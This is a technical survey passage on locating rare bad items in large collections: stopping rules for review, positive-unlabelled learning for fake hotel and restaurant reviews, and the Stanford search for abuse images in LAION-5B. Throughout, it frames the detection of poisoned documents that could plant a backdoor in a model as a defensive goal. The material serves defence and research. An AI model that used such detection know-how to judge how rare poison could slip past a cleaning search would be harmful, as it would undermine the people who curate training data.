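Random sampling requires a lot of reviewing when positives are rare, so Cormack and Grossman also devised two heuristics that need no random sample. Both use the gain curve, which plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. In a good search, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens, with a bend, or knee, in between.

The knee rule compares the rate of finds before the bend with the rate after it. Suppose the bend comes after 600 documents, and the reviewer found 300 relevant documents before it and 20 in the next 400. The rate before the bend is 0.5, and the rate after it is 21/400, or 0.0525, because the rule adds one to the later count to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio is about 9.5. Once the search has found 150 relevant documents, a ratio of 6 is enough to stop, so this search can stop. With fewer finds the threshold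 is higher (96 after 60 finds, for example), and the search never stops before the reviewer has checked 1,000 documents.

The rule assumes that a long flat stretch in the curve means few relevant documents remain. This is reasonable if the ranking works equally well on all of them. If the corpus holds two unrelated groups of poisoned documents and the seed comes from one, the curve will flatten after the first group, and the search will stop before it reaches the second.

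On Cormack and Grossman's eight collections, the knee rule reached 70% recall on 93% to 100% of topics. On one set of topics with few relevant documents, it took 3,857 readings on average, compared with 133,788 for the target method. They tuned the knee rule's settings partly on topics from one of these collections and used the others only for testing.

Their budget rule has the reviewer read further, to be safer. The reviewer continues until they have read as many documents as the target method would probably have needed for its random sample, on the view that reading down the ranking is a better use of the same effort. They stop when the slope ratio is at least 6 and the number of documents read is at least ten times the corpus size divided by the number of positives found, or when they have read 75% of the corpus. The rule reached 70% recall on 97% to 100% of topics. In a million documents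 with 100 positives, it would require reading at least 100,000.

Yang and colleagues compared the effort these rules require with that of an ideal search that stops exactly at the target. Across 450 simulated searches with a target of 70%, the knee rule took 2.4 times the ideal effort on average, and the budget rule took 4.0 times. Neither rule can be set to a different target.

### Estimating how many remain

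Other rules estimate the total number of positives, and the crudest uses a random sample taken at the start. If 12 of 1,000 sampled documents are relevant, a corpus of 100,000 should hold about 1,200, and a searcher who wants 95% recall stops after finding 1,140. But if the true total is only 1,000, the searcher never reaches 1,140 and ends up reading the entire corpus.

A hypergeometric test calculates how unlikely the latest results would be if recall were still below the target. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a version in 2020 that follows the ranking for a while and then switches to reading documents at random. Suppose the search has found 950 positives when it switches, with 10,000 documents unread. If recall is below 95%, at least 51 positives remain. The chance of finding none of them in about 570 random documents would be below 5%, so the search could stop there. With only 95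 positives found, as few as six might remain, and the search would have to read about 3,900 random documents without finding one. Running the test repeatedly also makes its nominal error rate less reliable. A second version skips the random reading and treats the ranked documents as a random sample. It usually stops late, because top-ranked documents contain more positives than random ones do.

*When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) introduced AutoStop, which combines searching and sampling. It draws documents at random but favours those near the top of the ranking, then corrects for this when estimating the total number of relevant documents. A relevant document that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because each document's chance of selection is known. However, random draws find relevant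 documents more slowly than reading straight down the ranking.

Yang and colleagues avoid extra sampling with a method called Quant, which adds up the classifier's predicted probabilities. If 1,000 unread documents each have a 2% predicted chance of being relevant, about 20 should be. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In their tests, the sum was usually too high in easy categories and too low in hard ones, where the classifier gave most documents a low score. Underestimates are more dangerous for a search, because positives the classifier fails to recognise are also missing from its estimate of how many remain.

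Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all catch. If most of the animals in a survey turned up only once, there are probably many that the survey missed. If most turned up repeatedly, it probably missed few. Chao's estimator puts this into a formula:

number missed ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, applied it to document search by running five searchers side by side: four different classifiers and one that picks at random. In one example, 500 readings turned up 92 relevant documents, 40 of them found by one searcher only and 33 by exactly two. The formula gives 40²/66, or about 24 missed, for a total of 116. The true total was 120.

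The estimate tends to be too low when some documents are harder to find than others. It also assumes the searchers work independently. The four classifiers kept separate training sets, but all represented documents by the same word counts. All four would probably miss a poisoned document with unremarkable words, leaving only the random searcher to find it.

Bron and colleagues tested many of these rules on 94 collections of scientific abstracts, with 30 different seeds for each. The collections were small, typically 3,000 to 5,000 documents, with about 2% of them relevant. The first four rules in the table had a recall target of 95%, and the other five have no adjustable target. "Cautious" versions use the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval.

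| Rule | Documents read | Mean recall | Runs reaching 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric test with random reading | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Quant, cautious | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoStop, cautious | 74% | 98% | 89% |
| Chao's estimator, cautious | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Target method, ten positives | 38% | 92% | 48% |
| Knee | 82% | 99% | 93% |
| Budget | 35% | 97% | 76% |
| 2,399 documents plus 1.2 per find | 68% | 99% | 95% |
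| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |

No rule in the table reached 95% recall in at least 95% of runs with less than half the documents read. A perfectly timed stop would have required reading only 22% of the documents on average. Quant never triggered a stop, and the knee rule triggered one in only a third of runs, probably because many collections had fewer than 100 relevant documents.

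The target method met its guarantee, reaching 70% recall in 97% of runs. Chao's estimator, used with a 95% confidence interval, met its target in only 70% of runs. Simply stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row was more reliable than Chao's estimator and required about the same amount of reading. That rule may do much worse on a large corpus, where 200 documents are a tiny fraction of what remains.

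AutoStop also scales poorly. Its estimation step uses about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and memory use grows with the square of the number of documents. A million documents would need nearly 90 terabytes unless the searcher split them into separate parts.

### Is recall the right goal?

A newer approach is to train a neural network to decide when to stop. In *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025) divide a ranking into 100 batches. After each batch, the network receives the share of relevant documents in every batch so far, a classifier's predictions for the remaining batches and the recall target, and it outputs "stop" or "continue". In training, the reward is highest for stopping at the batch where the search reaches the target, and it falls with distance from that batch. If the search reaches the target at batch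 40, stopping there gives a reward of 1, while stopping at batch 20 or 70 gives 0.5. Changing the shape of this reward shifts the network towards either higher recall or less reading.

With a target of 90%, the method required reading only 1% to 7% of the documents. It reached the target on 64% to 94% of topics in five of the six collections (the sixth had just two topics). It offers no statistical guarantee, and it must be trained on past searches in which every relevant document is known. A searcher could train it on deliberately poisoned corpora, but it might then stop at the wrong time on a different kind of attack.

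That method still aims at a recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) presents a method that instead stops when the documents found so far settle the question that prompted the search. The paper's example is a medical review of whether a diagnostic test detects at least 75% of cases. After each relevant study, the method pools the results so far and computes a 95% confidence interval. It stops when the whole interval is above or below 75%. Over 135 review questions, it left 74% of the documents unread and reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 93% of the time, with an average recall of only 42%. A target method with five hidden studies agreed with the full evidence in nearly every case, but left only 33% of the documents unread.

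In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) add the cost of reading. The searcher continues only while

ρ × EVPI > c

where ρ is the chance that the next document provides useful evidence, c is the cost of reading it and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. EVPI measures how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if the searcher knew the truth. It is small when the searcher is already nearly certain, or when a wrong decision would do little harm.

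They tested this on patent applications, where a single earlier document describing the same invention is enough to reject a claim. In a setting that required strong evidence for rejection, their simplest rule read 3.4 documents per application and made the right decision 89% of the time. The certification rule of Lewis and colleagues read 2,148 and was right every time. The comparison heavily favours the simplest rule because each document read carries a penalty of 0.001. The penalty for 2,148 documents is 2.148, while a correct decision was worth at most 0.4. If each rule still read as many documents as it did here, the penalty per document would have to be about a hundred times smaller for the extra accuracy to outweigh the extra reading.

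Whether recall matters for training data depends on what the searcher plans to do. Someone deciding whether to withdraw an image corpus may need to find only one illegal image, while someone cleaning a corpus needs to find the rest. Even then, a percentage can be a misleading target, because 95% recall leaves about 12 poisoned documents out of 250 but 5,000 out of 100,000. If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, the searcher needs a limit on how many are left. Cormack and Grossman also doubted fixed thresholds, which can count 69% recall as a failure and 71% as a success. They suggested a penalty equal to the square of the missing share, so that large shortfalls count much more than small ones.

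### The sample must be random

All the guarantees in this section depend on a random draw with known chances of selection. In the rule of Lewis and colleagues, every positive in the corpus must have the same chance of entering the hidden sample. The sample must also stay hidden from the classifier. If the classifier trains on those documents, it will find them sooner than other positives, and the search will stop too early. Cormack and Grossman extend this requirement to people, so anyone who writes queries or chooses documents must not know what is in the sample.

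The person labelling the sample must also be able to recognise positives. A poisoned image that looks clean to them never enters the sample, so the certificate covers only the kinds of poison they can see. It also does not cover mistakes in the main review, because a document counts as found once the search has shown it to a reviewer, even if the reviewer then passes it as clean.

A seed found by accident fails the first of these conditions. The keyword filter, for example, catches only the crude documents, which are 60 of the 100 bad ones. If the filter supplies 14 crude documents, and a search run without using those 14 finds them all, the result at best certifies 80% recall among the crude documents, or 48% overall. But the searcher doesn't know what share of the bad documents is crude, and so can't calculate the overall figure. More documents from the same filter would not help, because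 they give no information about recall among the polite ones. The seed can still be used to start the search, but the positives used to certify recall have to come from reading documents sampled at random from the whole corpus.

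## Deceptive reviews: learning from positives and unlabelled text

The ranking loop and the certification rules both depend on a reviewer who can recognise a bad example, but people mostly can't recognise fake hotel reviews. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid online workers to write 400 fake glowing reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and collected 400 reviews of the same hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor. Three students who tried to spot the fakes did about as well as chance and disagreed about which reviews were fake. The most accurate student was right about 60% of the time. A classifier trained on labelled reviews of both kinds, using little more than pairs of adjacent words, got almost 90% right.

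Fake and genuine reviews do differ in wording, though not in ways that readers notice. The fakes used "my husband", "experience" and "vacation" more often. But the classifier needed hundreds of reviews known to be genuine, which a review site rarely has. The site may confirm a few fakes, perhaps from payment records, but it can hardly prove that a guest is honest. PU learning uses only the few known fakes and the unlabelled reviews. It relies on assumptions about how the known fakes were found instead of human labels for the other reviews.

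### Guessing which reviews are genuine

The simplest PU method begins by treating every unlabelled review as genuine. It trains a classifier, drops the unlabelled reviews it classifies as fake, and retrains on the rest. Repeating these steps should gradually remove hidden fakes from the supposedly genuine set.

Hernández Fusilier, Guzmán Cabrera and colleagues (2013), in *Using PU-Learning to Detect Deceptive Opinion Spam*, tried this on the Chicago reviews with 20 to 120 known fakes. The unlabelled set contained 320 genuine reviews and 200 hidden fakes, and a separate test set contained 80 of each. With 100 known fakes, repeatedly dropping suspected fakes cut the set treated as genuine from 520 reviews to 140 and raised recall from 43% to 90%, at 78% precision. With 20 known fakes, the method found two of the 80 test fakes.

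The 90% figure was probably partly luck, since it came from a single random split of the data and recall was lower with 120 known fakes than with 100. Hernández Fusilier, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Positive and Negative Deceptive Opinions using PU-learning*, averaged results over five splits and added negative hotel reviews.

| Known fakes | Recall, glowing | Precision, glowing | Recall, hostile | Precision, hostile |
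|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 90% | 21% | 93% |
| 80 | 42% | 84% | 33% | 85% |
| 100 | 73% | 85% | 47% | 83% |
| 120 | 70% | 80% | 60% | 79% |

Seeds of 20 or 40 fake reviews gave poor results even when the researchers removed all the hidden fakes from the unlabelled pile, so the main problem was that so few examples could not represent the variety of fakes. Hostile fakes were harder to find than favourable ones, probably because their vocabulary was larger. One classifier trained on both kinds did better than two separate ones, so someone with a small, mixed seed may do well not to split it.

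For seeds smaller than about 50, the 2013 paper recommends a one-class classifier, which learns from the known fakes alone. With 20 known fakes, it had a recall of 31% and a precision of 50%. But half of the test reviews were fake, so flagging reviews at random would have had the same precision.

The precision figures in the table also depend on that even split. With 100 known fakes, the classifier wrongly flagged 13% of the genuine reviews. If only 1 review in 10,000 were fake, about 1 in 1,800 flagged reviews would be fake.

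### Spies among the unlabelled

A more careful method uses some of the known fakes to decide which unlabelled reviews are safe to call genuine. It works as follows:

1. Take a random 15% of the known fakes and hide them among the unlabelled reviews. These are the spies.
2. Train a classifier to separate the remaining known fakes from the unlabelled reviews, spies included.
3. Look at the spies' scores and choose a threshold that nearly all of them exceed.
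4. Treat the unlabelled reviews below the threshold as reliably genuine.
5. Train a new classifier on all the known fakes and the reliably genuine reviews, then use it to sort out the rest.

With 100 known fakes, there are 15 spies. If 14 of them score above 0.2, the searcher might set the threshold there and accept that about 1 in 15 hidden fakes will end up among the "genuine" reviews. This works only if the spies score like the hidden fakes, which requires the seed to be a random sample of all fakes. The seed must also be reasonably large, because 15% of five known fakes is less than one spy.

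Li, Liu and colleagues (2014) applied the method to restaurant reviews from Dianping, a Chinese review site, in *Spotting Fake Reviews using Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They wanted fakes from a working website because people paid by researchers to invent a hotel stay may write differently from real spammers. Dianping's own filter is nearly always right when it calls a review fake, but nobody knows how many fakes it misses. The data consisted of 3,476 reviews the filter had caught and 3,476 it had let through.

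An ordinary classifier that treated the second group as genuine had 52% recall and 54% precision. One version of the spy method raised recall to 72%, with 53% precision, but it also flagged about 64% of the reviews that Dianping had let through. Another version reportedly reached 89% recall with 44% precision, but those figures do not fit an evenly split test set. With 89% recall on such a set, precision would be at least 47%, even if the method flagged every review that Dianping had let through.

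Some of the apparent false positives were probably fakes that Dianping had missed. Li and colleagues looked for flagged reviews whose writers had posted near-copies of their own work or averaged at least two reviews per active day. Counting these as fakes, which Dianping's engineers agreed was right, raised the precision of the 72% version to 68%. But two reviews a day is not very suspicious. With a threshold of six, precision was 62%, about the same as the ordinary classifier's after the same correction.

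### Dividing by a constant

Both methods try to guess individual labels. Elkan and Noto showed in 2008 that under SCAR there is a more direct route. Write y = 1 for a fake review and s = 1 for one in the seed, and let x stand for its wording. The label frequency c is the share of all fakes that are in the seed. SCAR means that every fake had the same chance c of getting there, whatever its wording. Since the seed contains only fakes,

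Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) × Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = c × Pr(y = 1 | x)

and therefore

Pr(y = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) / c

An ordinary classifier can estimate Pr(s = 1 | x), because the searcher knows which reviews are in the seed. Dividing its output by c gives the probability that a review is fake. Bekker and Davis point out that the division does not change the order of the reviews, so a searcher who only wants a ranking can ignore c.

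Counting the fakes does require c. One way to estimate it is to average the classifier's scores on known fakes held back from training. If no genuine review has the same wording as a fake, every fake has Pr(y = 1 | x) = 1, so its score is c. With s known fakes among N reviews, the formulas are

total number of fakes = s / c

prevalence = s / (cN)

A hypothetical site has 1,000 reviews, 100 of them fake. Sixty of the fakes gush about the service and the other 40 mention a husband, while the 900 genuine reviews do neither. The site knows of 20 fakes, a random sample in which 12 gush and eight mention a husband. An ideal classifier scores each review by its probability of being a known fake, which is 12/60 = 0.2 for gushing reviews, 8/40 = 0.2 for those that mention a husband, and zero for the rest. The known fakes have an average score of 0.2, so the estimated total is 20/0.2 = 100, which is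 correct. If a search has found 70 fakes, its recall can then be estimated at 70% without anyone reading more reviews.

The same approach gives the precision of any classifier. Its recall is the share of held-back known fakes that it flags, and

precision = prevalence × recall / share of all reviews flagged

If a classifier flags 150 of the 1,000 reviews and 90% of the held-back fakes, its precision is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.15, or 60%.

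The estimate fails when the two classes overlap. If 100 genuine reviews also gush or mention a husband, in the same proportions as the fakes, every score in those groups halves to 0.1. The average then gives an estimate of 200 fakes, twice the true number, so the searcher will underestimate recall. Using the highest score instead of the average requires less separation between the classes, because one kind of wording found only in fakes is enough to determine c. If some genuine reviews resemble every kind of fake, the data are consistent with many values of c.

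### Estimating errors without known negatives

Another family of methods uses the prevalence during training. A classifier makes two kinds of error: it misses a share M of the fakes and flags a share F of the genuine reviews. With prevalence π, its overall error rate is

error = πM + (1 − π)F

The seed gives an estimate of M, but F seems to require genuine reviews. However, the share of all reviews flagged, A, is easy to count, and it consists of flagged fakes, π(1 − M), plus flagged genuine reviews, (1 − π)F. Subtracting the fakes leaves

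(1 − π)F = A − π(1 − M)

Suppose a classifier for the same site flags the 60 gushing fakes and 90 genuine reviews. Then A is 0.15 and M, measured on the random seed, is 0.4. The flagged genuine reviews add 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.09 to the error rate, and the missed fakes add 0.04. The total is 13%, which matches a direct count of 40 missed fakes and 90 false alarms.

Du Plessis and colleagues turned this into a training method by replacing counts of errors with a smooth penalty, or loss, that a computer can minimise step by step. In the notation of Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, the estimate for a classifier g is

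R(g) = π R_P⁺(g) + R_U⁻(g) − π R_P⁻(g)

R_P⁺ is the average loss on the known positives when the target label is "positive". R_P⁻ is their average loss when the target label is "negative", and R_U⁻ is the same for the unlabelled examples. The estimate is unbiased if SCAR holds and π is correct.

A neural network can exploit the minus sign. If it memorises the 20 known fakes and flags nothing else, M appears to be zero and A is 0.02. The estimated error rate is 0 + 0.02 − 0.1 = −8%, when the classifier actually misses 80 fakes and has an error rate of 8%. A perfect classifier has an estimated error of zero, so training would prefer the one that memorised the seed. Kiryo and colleagues' correction uses the fact that genuine reviews cannot contribute a negative amount of error:

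R(g) = π R_P⁺(g) + max{0, R_U⁻(g) − π R_P⁻(g)}

A classifier that memorises the seed now scores zero, no better than a perfect classifier. In practice, whenever the second term drops below zero on a batch of examples, training takes a step that pushes it back up.

### What a biased seed does to the estimates

All these formulas treat the seed as a random sample. The next table shows what happens on the same site if the 20 known fakes come mostly or entirely from the gushing group. In each case, the search has found the 60 gushing fakes and none of the others, so true recall is 60%.

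| Known fakes (gushing + husband) | Score, gushing | Score, husband | Estimated c | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100 | 60% |
| 18 + 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 73 | 82.5% |
| 20 + 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 60 | 100% |

A better statistical method cannot correct the estimate in the last row. A site with only 60 fakes, a random seed and 40 honest guests who mention their husbands would produce exactly the same data, so any method that estimates 100 fakes for the site in the last row must also estimate 100 for this one, which is 40 too many.

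The error estimate goes wrong in the same way. For the classifier that flags the gushing fakes and 90 genuine reviews, a seed of 20 gushing fakes suggests that M is zero, and the estimated error rate falls from the true 13% to 5%. Zavitsanos and Paliouras give a general formula for the difference:

bias = π × Cov(e(x)/c, ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

The propensity score e(x) is the chance that a fake with wording x enters the seed, and ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the losses for treating it as fake and as genuine. The covariance, taken over all fakes, measures how far the easily discovered fakes are also the ones the classifier gets right. In the example it is −0.8, which gives a bias of −8 percentage points. Under SCAR, e(x) always equals c, so the bias is zero. The bias comes from how the seed was found, so changing the loss function does not remove it.

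SCAR needs to hold only for the features the classifier uses, and Li and colleagues relied on this to defend their recall figures. Dianping's filter uses reviewers' behaviour and not their wording, whereas the classifier uses only the text. If behaviour and wording are unrelated, the fakes the filter caught are a random sample with respect to text. Someone whose known bad training examples came from server logs could make a similar argument. The argument is not entirely convincing for reviews, because a person who posts many a day has less time for each and may copy old ones. The fakes the filter caught may well read differently from the rest as a result.

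### Repairs and what they assume

If the searcher knows the propensity scores, weighting can correct the bias, as in AutoStop. In the second row of the table, the scores are 0.3 for gushing fakes and 0.05 for husband fakes, so each known husband fake counts as 20 and the estimate is 18/0.3 + 2/0.05 = 100, the correct total.

Those scores are hard to find. The classifier's output for husband reviews is 0.05, which is the product of e(x) and the probability that such a review is fake. All 40 reviews might be fake, each with a 5% chance of discovery, or only two might be fake, both already known. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis separate the two factors by assuming that discovery depends on only some of the features. That might be reasonable if, for example, the site checked recent reviews more closely and ignored wording.

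Errors in small propensity scores do the most damage. An estimate of 0.025 instead of 0.05 would count the 40 husband fakes as 80. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rescales the weights to add up to 1, so an error that halves or doubles every score cancels out. It also penalises the network that estimates the scores for giving known positives a score near 1 and everything else a score near 0. With deliberately biased seeds, the correction raised the accuracy of Kiryo and colleagues' method from 87.8% to 92.5% on images of handwritten digits. The gains were much smaller on photographs of objects (82.5% to 83.3%) and brain scans for Alzheimer's disease (69.2% to 69.4%). The method requires the prevalence to be known, and weighting does not help with a group that has no member in the seed.

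Arbitrary-positive learning can handle such a group, but it needs a second collection of reviews. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed in 2020 that the known positives can differ completely from the ones being sought, as long as the negatives look the same in both collections. A site might have an older set of reviews in which the known fakes are typical of the fakes in it. The site would use the older set to work out what genuine reviews look like, then search the new set for reviews that don't fit. The method needs to be given the share of fakes in both sets, and it will mistake genuine reviews for fakes if the way honest guests write has changed.

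A third approach keeps the classifier that separates the seed from everything else and changes only its cut-off. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) combines this with results from robust statistics, which deals with contaminated data, so it doesn't need to estimate a propensity score for every example. It replaces SCAR with a weaker assumption about how positives enter the seed, which includes several of the usual assumptions as special cases. In the second row of the table, any cut-off between 0 and 0.05 separates the fakes from the genuine reviews, so moving the cut-off is enough. In the third row, no cut-off can separate husband fakes from genuine reviews, because both score zero.

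Some kinds of bias leave the ranking intact. Bekker and Davis describe one such bias in their "probabilistic gap" assumption, under which a positive is less likely to be in the seed the more it resembles a negative. Obvious fakes then score too high relative to subtle ones, but the order stays correct. A searcher who reads down the ranking can still reach the subtle fakes, but will misestimate how many remain.

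### Kinds of fake that the seed does not contain

A PU classifier learns to separate the known positives from everything else, so it usually misses new kinds of bad examples. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this on two-dimensional data in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*. The PU classifier detected anomalies near the known ones but missed those elsewhere, even though they were also far from the normal points.

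Their fix combines PU learning with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each example and then tries to rebuild it. Autoencoders rebuild familiar examples well and unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error can measure how unusual an example is. But ordinary training would also teach the network to rebuild the anomalies hidden in the unlabelled data. Takahashi and colleagues therefore subtract the anomalies' estimated contribution, just as the unbiased error estimate subtracts that of the fakes, and train the network to rebuild the known anomalies badly. The combined detector recognised the known kinds of anomaly and, to some extent, new ones.

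This helps only if the new kind is unusual. A fake review that mentions a husband is ordinary English, and an autoencoder would reconstruct it as easily as a genuine one. The same goes for a poisoned example that an attacker wrote to blend in.

### How rare can the bad examples be?

Published scores for PU methods are often too optimistic. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that many studies had used labelled negatives to choose their settings, although PU learning is meant for people who have none. When they compared the methods under the same conditions, no method was best in every case, and some early, simple ones did well.

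Another flaw arises when the seed is removed from the data, because many methods are designed for unlabelled data that is a sample of the whole corpus. Removing the seed lowers the prevalence among the remaining examples from π to (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ). On the example site, 80 fakes remain among 980 reviews, or 8.2% instead of 10%. Methods that did not account for the change did markedly worse. The change hardly matters when the seed contains only a small share of the bad examples.

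Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend choosing between classifiers by a version of the AUC that needs no negatives. The AUC is the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative. Comparing known positives with unlabelled examples instead gives

observed AUC = (1 − π) × true AUC + π/2

where π is the prevalence among the unlabelled examples. A classifier with a higher true AUC therefore has a higher observed one too, and when positives are rare the two are almost equal. The formula requires a random seed, and a small seed gives a noisy figure. A high AUC can also mean little in a large corpus. With an AUC of 0.99 and a billion harmless documents, an average of 10 million would rank above each bad one.

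Zavitsanos and Paliouras tested PU methods on 14 datasets with 1% to 14% positives. Their own method uses focal loss, which concentrates training on hard cases. It multiplies the usual loss for a positive by (1 − p)³, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct answer. This reduces the loss to a thousandth of its usual value when p = 0.9, but only to 73% when p = 0.1.

When a random quarter of the positives were known, the method's average precision across recall levels was 0.52. The same kind of classifier scored 0.22 when it treated all unlabelled examples as negative, and 0.65 when it had every label. Hiding the positives that most resembled negatives lowered the method's score only to 0.50. Neural networks trained with the unbiased estimate or its non-negative correction scored about 0.12, compared with roughly 0.06 for a random ranking. Assuming a prevalence anywhere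 from a quarter to four times the true value did fairly little harm, although large underestimates hurt most. But when the size of an attack is unknown, the assumed prevalence could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

They also tried a more realistic case, using 47,086 annual reports from American companies. About 1% contained financial misstatements, and about 40% of those in the training years had not yet been discovered. If an auditor read as many top-ranked reports as there were misstated ones, about 20% of the reports read would be misstated, compared with 18.2% for the best earlier method. Recall at that point is also 20%.

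The newest approach needs no training on the dataset it is applied to. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many artificial PU problems. Given the known positives and unlabelled examples of a new problem, it outputs the probability that each unlabelled example is positive, all in one pass. Its average AUC on 20 real datasets was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the best of four older methods. But the artificial problems had at most 20 features and 300 known positives, and all assumed SCAR.

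The prevalence in all these tests was far higher than it would be for a rare poison.

| Data | Positives known to the searcher | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Hernández Fusilier and colleagues) | 20 to 120 | 38% of the unlabelled reviews |
| In-context learning, artificial problems (Liu and colleagues) | 100 to 300 | 10% to 90% |
| In-context learning, real datasets (Liu and colleagues) | about 200 | about 50% |
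| 14 imbalanced datasets (Zavitsanos and Paliouras) | 25% to 75% of all positives | 1% to 14% |
| Financial misstatements (Zavitsanos and Paliouras) | about 60% of all positives | 1% |
| 250 poisoned documents in a billion | a handful | 0.000025% |

At such a low prevalence, the requirement that the classes be separable is extremely strict. Suppose a searcher knows 10 of the 250 poisoned documents, chosen at random, and the classifier cannot tell the 250 apart from 1,000 harmless ones. Those 1,000 are one in a million of the harmless documents, a far lower false-positive rate than any classifier in these studies achieved. Each of the 1,250 documents gets a score of 10/1,250, or 0.008, and dividing 10 by 0.008 gives an estimate of 1,250 poisoned documents, five times too many. A searcher who had found all 250 would therefore estimate recall at 20% instead of 100%.

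## Abuse images in LAION-5B: from 27 matches to thousands of candidates

In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. He could not look at the images himself, because US law bars most researchers from viewing such material, even to verify it. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. The German non-profit LAION compiled it, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because the list contains only links and captions, anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images.

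Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined two kinds of digital fingerprint with a nearest-neighbour search and a classifier. People outside Stanford viewed the candidate images.

### Finding a seed without seeing it

Thiel began with a tip about suspicious links, but none of the links he tested matched a known abuse image, so he had to find his own seed. He explained how he did this in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

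Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that changes little when somebody resizes or recompresses an image. The service compares each hash with those of known abuse images. It fetches each image from its link, so he never had to download one. By default it accepted about five links a second, and at that rate checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years.

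He therefore needed a way to rank the entries. LAION had already published a safety score for each one, from 0 to 1, which was a classifier's estimate of how likely the image was to be unsuitable for viewing at work. Thiel sent the highest-scoring images to PhotoDNA. Across all its steps, the search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), or about half a percent of the dataset.

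Thiel sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them. The staff checked the matches before he used any as a seed, because a mistaken match, such as a photo of a toaster, would have filled the next step's results with similar photos.

### The neighbours of 27 images

LAION had also published an embedding of each image, computed by CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with captions. Thiel could therefore find the images whose embeddings were closest to that of a confirmed image without opening any of them. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the results for the first segment of one of the dataset's three parts.

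| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches used as the seed | 27 |
| Nearest neighbours returned as candidates | 2,773 |
| Candidates still online | 1,954 |
| New PhotoDNA matches | 88 |
| Distinct images among the new matches | 43 |

About 1 in 22 of the candidates that PhotoDNA could check was a known abuse image. LAION later matched about one link in 2.6 million across the whole dataset, so matches were roughly 100,000 times more common among these candidates than in a random sample. The embedding worked well because it represents what an image shows, which is also what makes these images bad.

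The new matches were less varied than their number suggests. Some images appeared up to eight times, and copies are the easiest images for a nearest-neighbour search to find. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that related images of the same victims also clustered together. Finding copies is weak evidence that the search would find abuse images unlike the seed. Removing them is still worthwhile, because a model is more likely to reproduce an image that appears repeatedly in its training data.

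Thiel told Hendrix that this step produced hundreds of thousands of candidates over the whole project, including images that the safety score had not ranked near the top.

### A hash list as the reviewer

Checking images against a hash list is fast and consistent, and nobody has to look at them. But it can only confirm abuse images that someone has already found, reported and hashed. The 1,866 online candidates that did not match may include abuse images that no organisation had yet recorded. In PU learning, they count as unlabelled rather than negative, so anyone retraining a classifier should not use them as examples of harmless images.

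Thiel partly filled this gap with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. The classifier was built to recognise abuse images not on any list. He ran it on images that PhotoDNA had not matched and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre, where people made the final decision, so this was the only part of the search that could add new kinds of image to the known ones.

Matches can also be wrong. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced this figure to a 2019 report by one of the tool's creators, which does not explain how he arrived at it. They hashed unaltered photographs of faces and found near-matches between visibly different pictures after about 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on the threshold. An accidental match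 is rare for any one pair, since even 25,000 images make about 300 million pairs, but a scan of a web-scale dataset compares billions of images with millions of hashes.

The searcher has to choose how close two hashes must be to count as a match. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* describes how a looser threshold matches more altered copies but also more unrelated images. Thiel expected a few false matches, which the Canadian centre's checks were meant to catch.

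### How much did the Stanford search find?

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008 (31%), as 404 Media reported. The search's precision could be higher than 31%, because many of the other 2,218 may well be abuse images that nobody could check. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the centre confirmed matches "where possible", and about 30% of all the links Thiel tested were dead.

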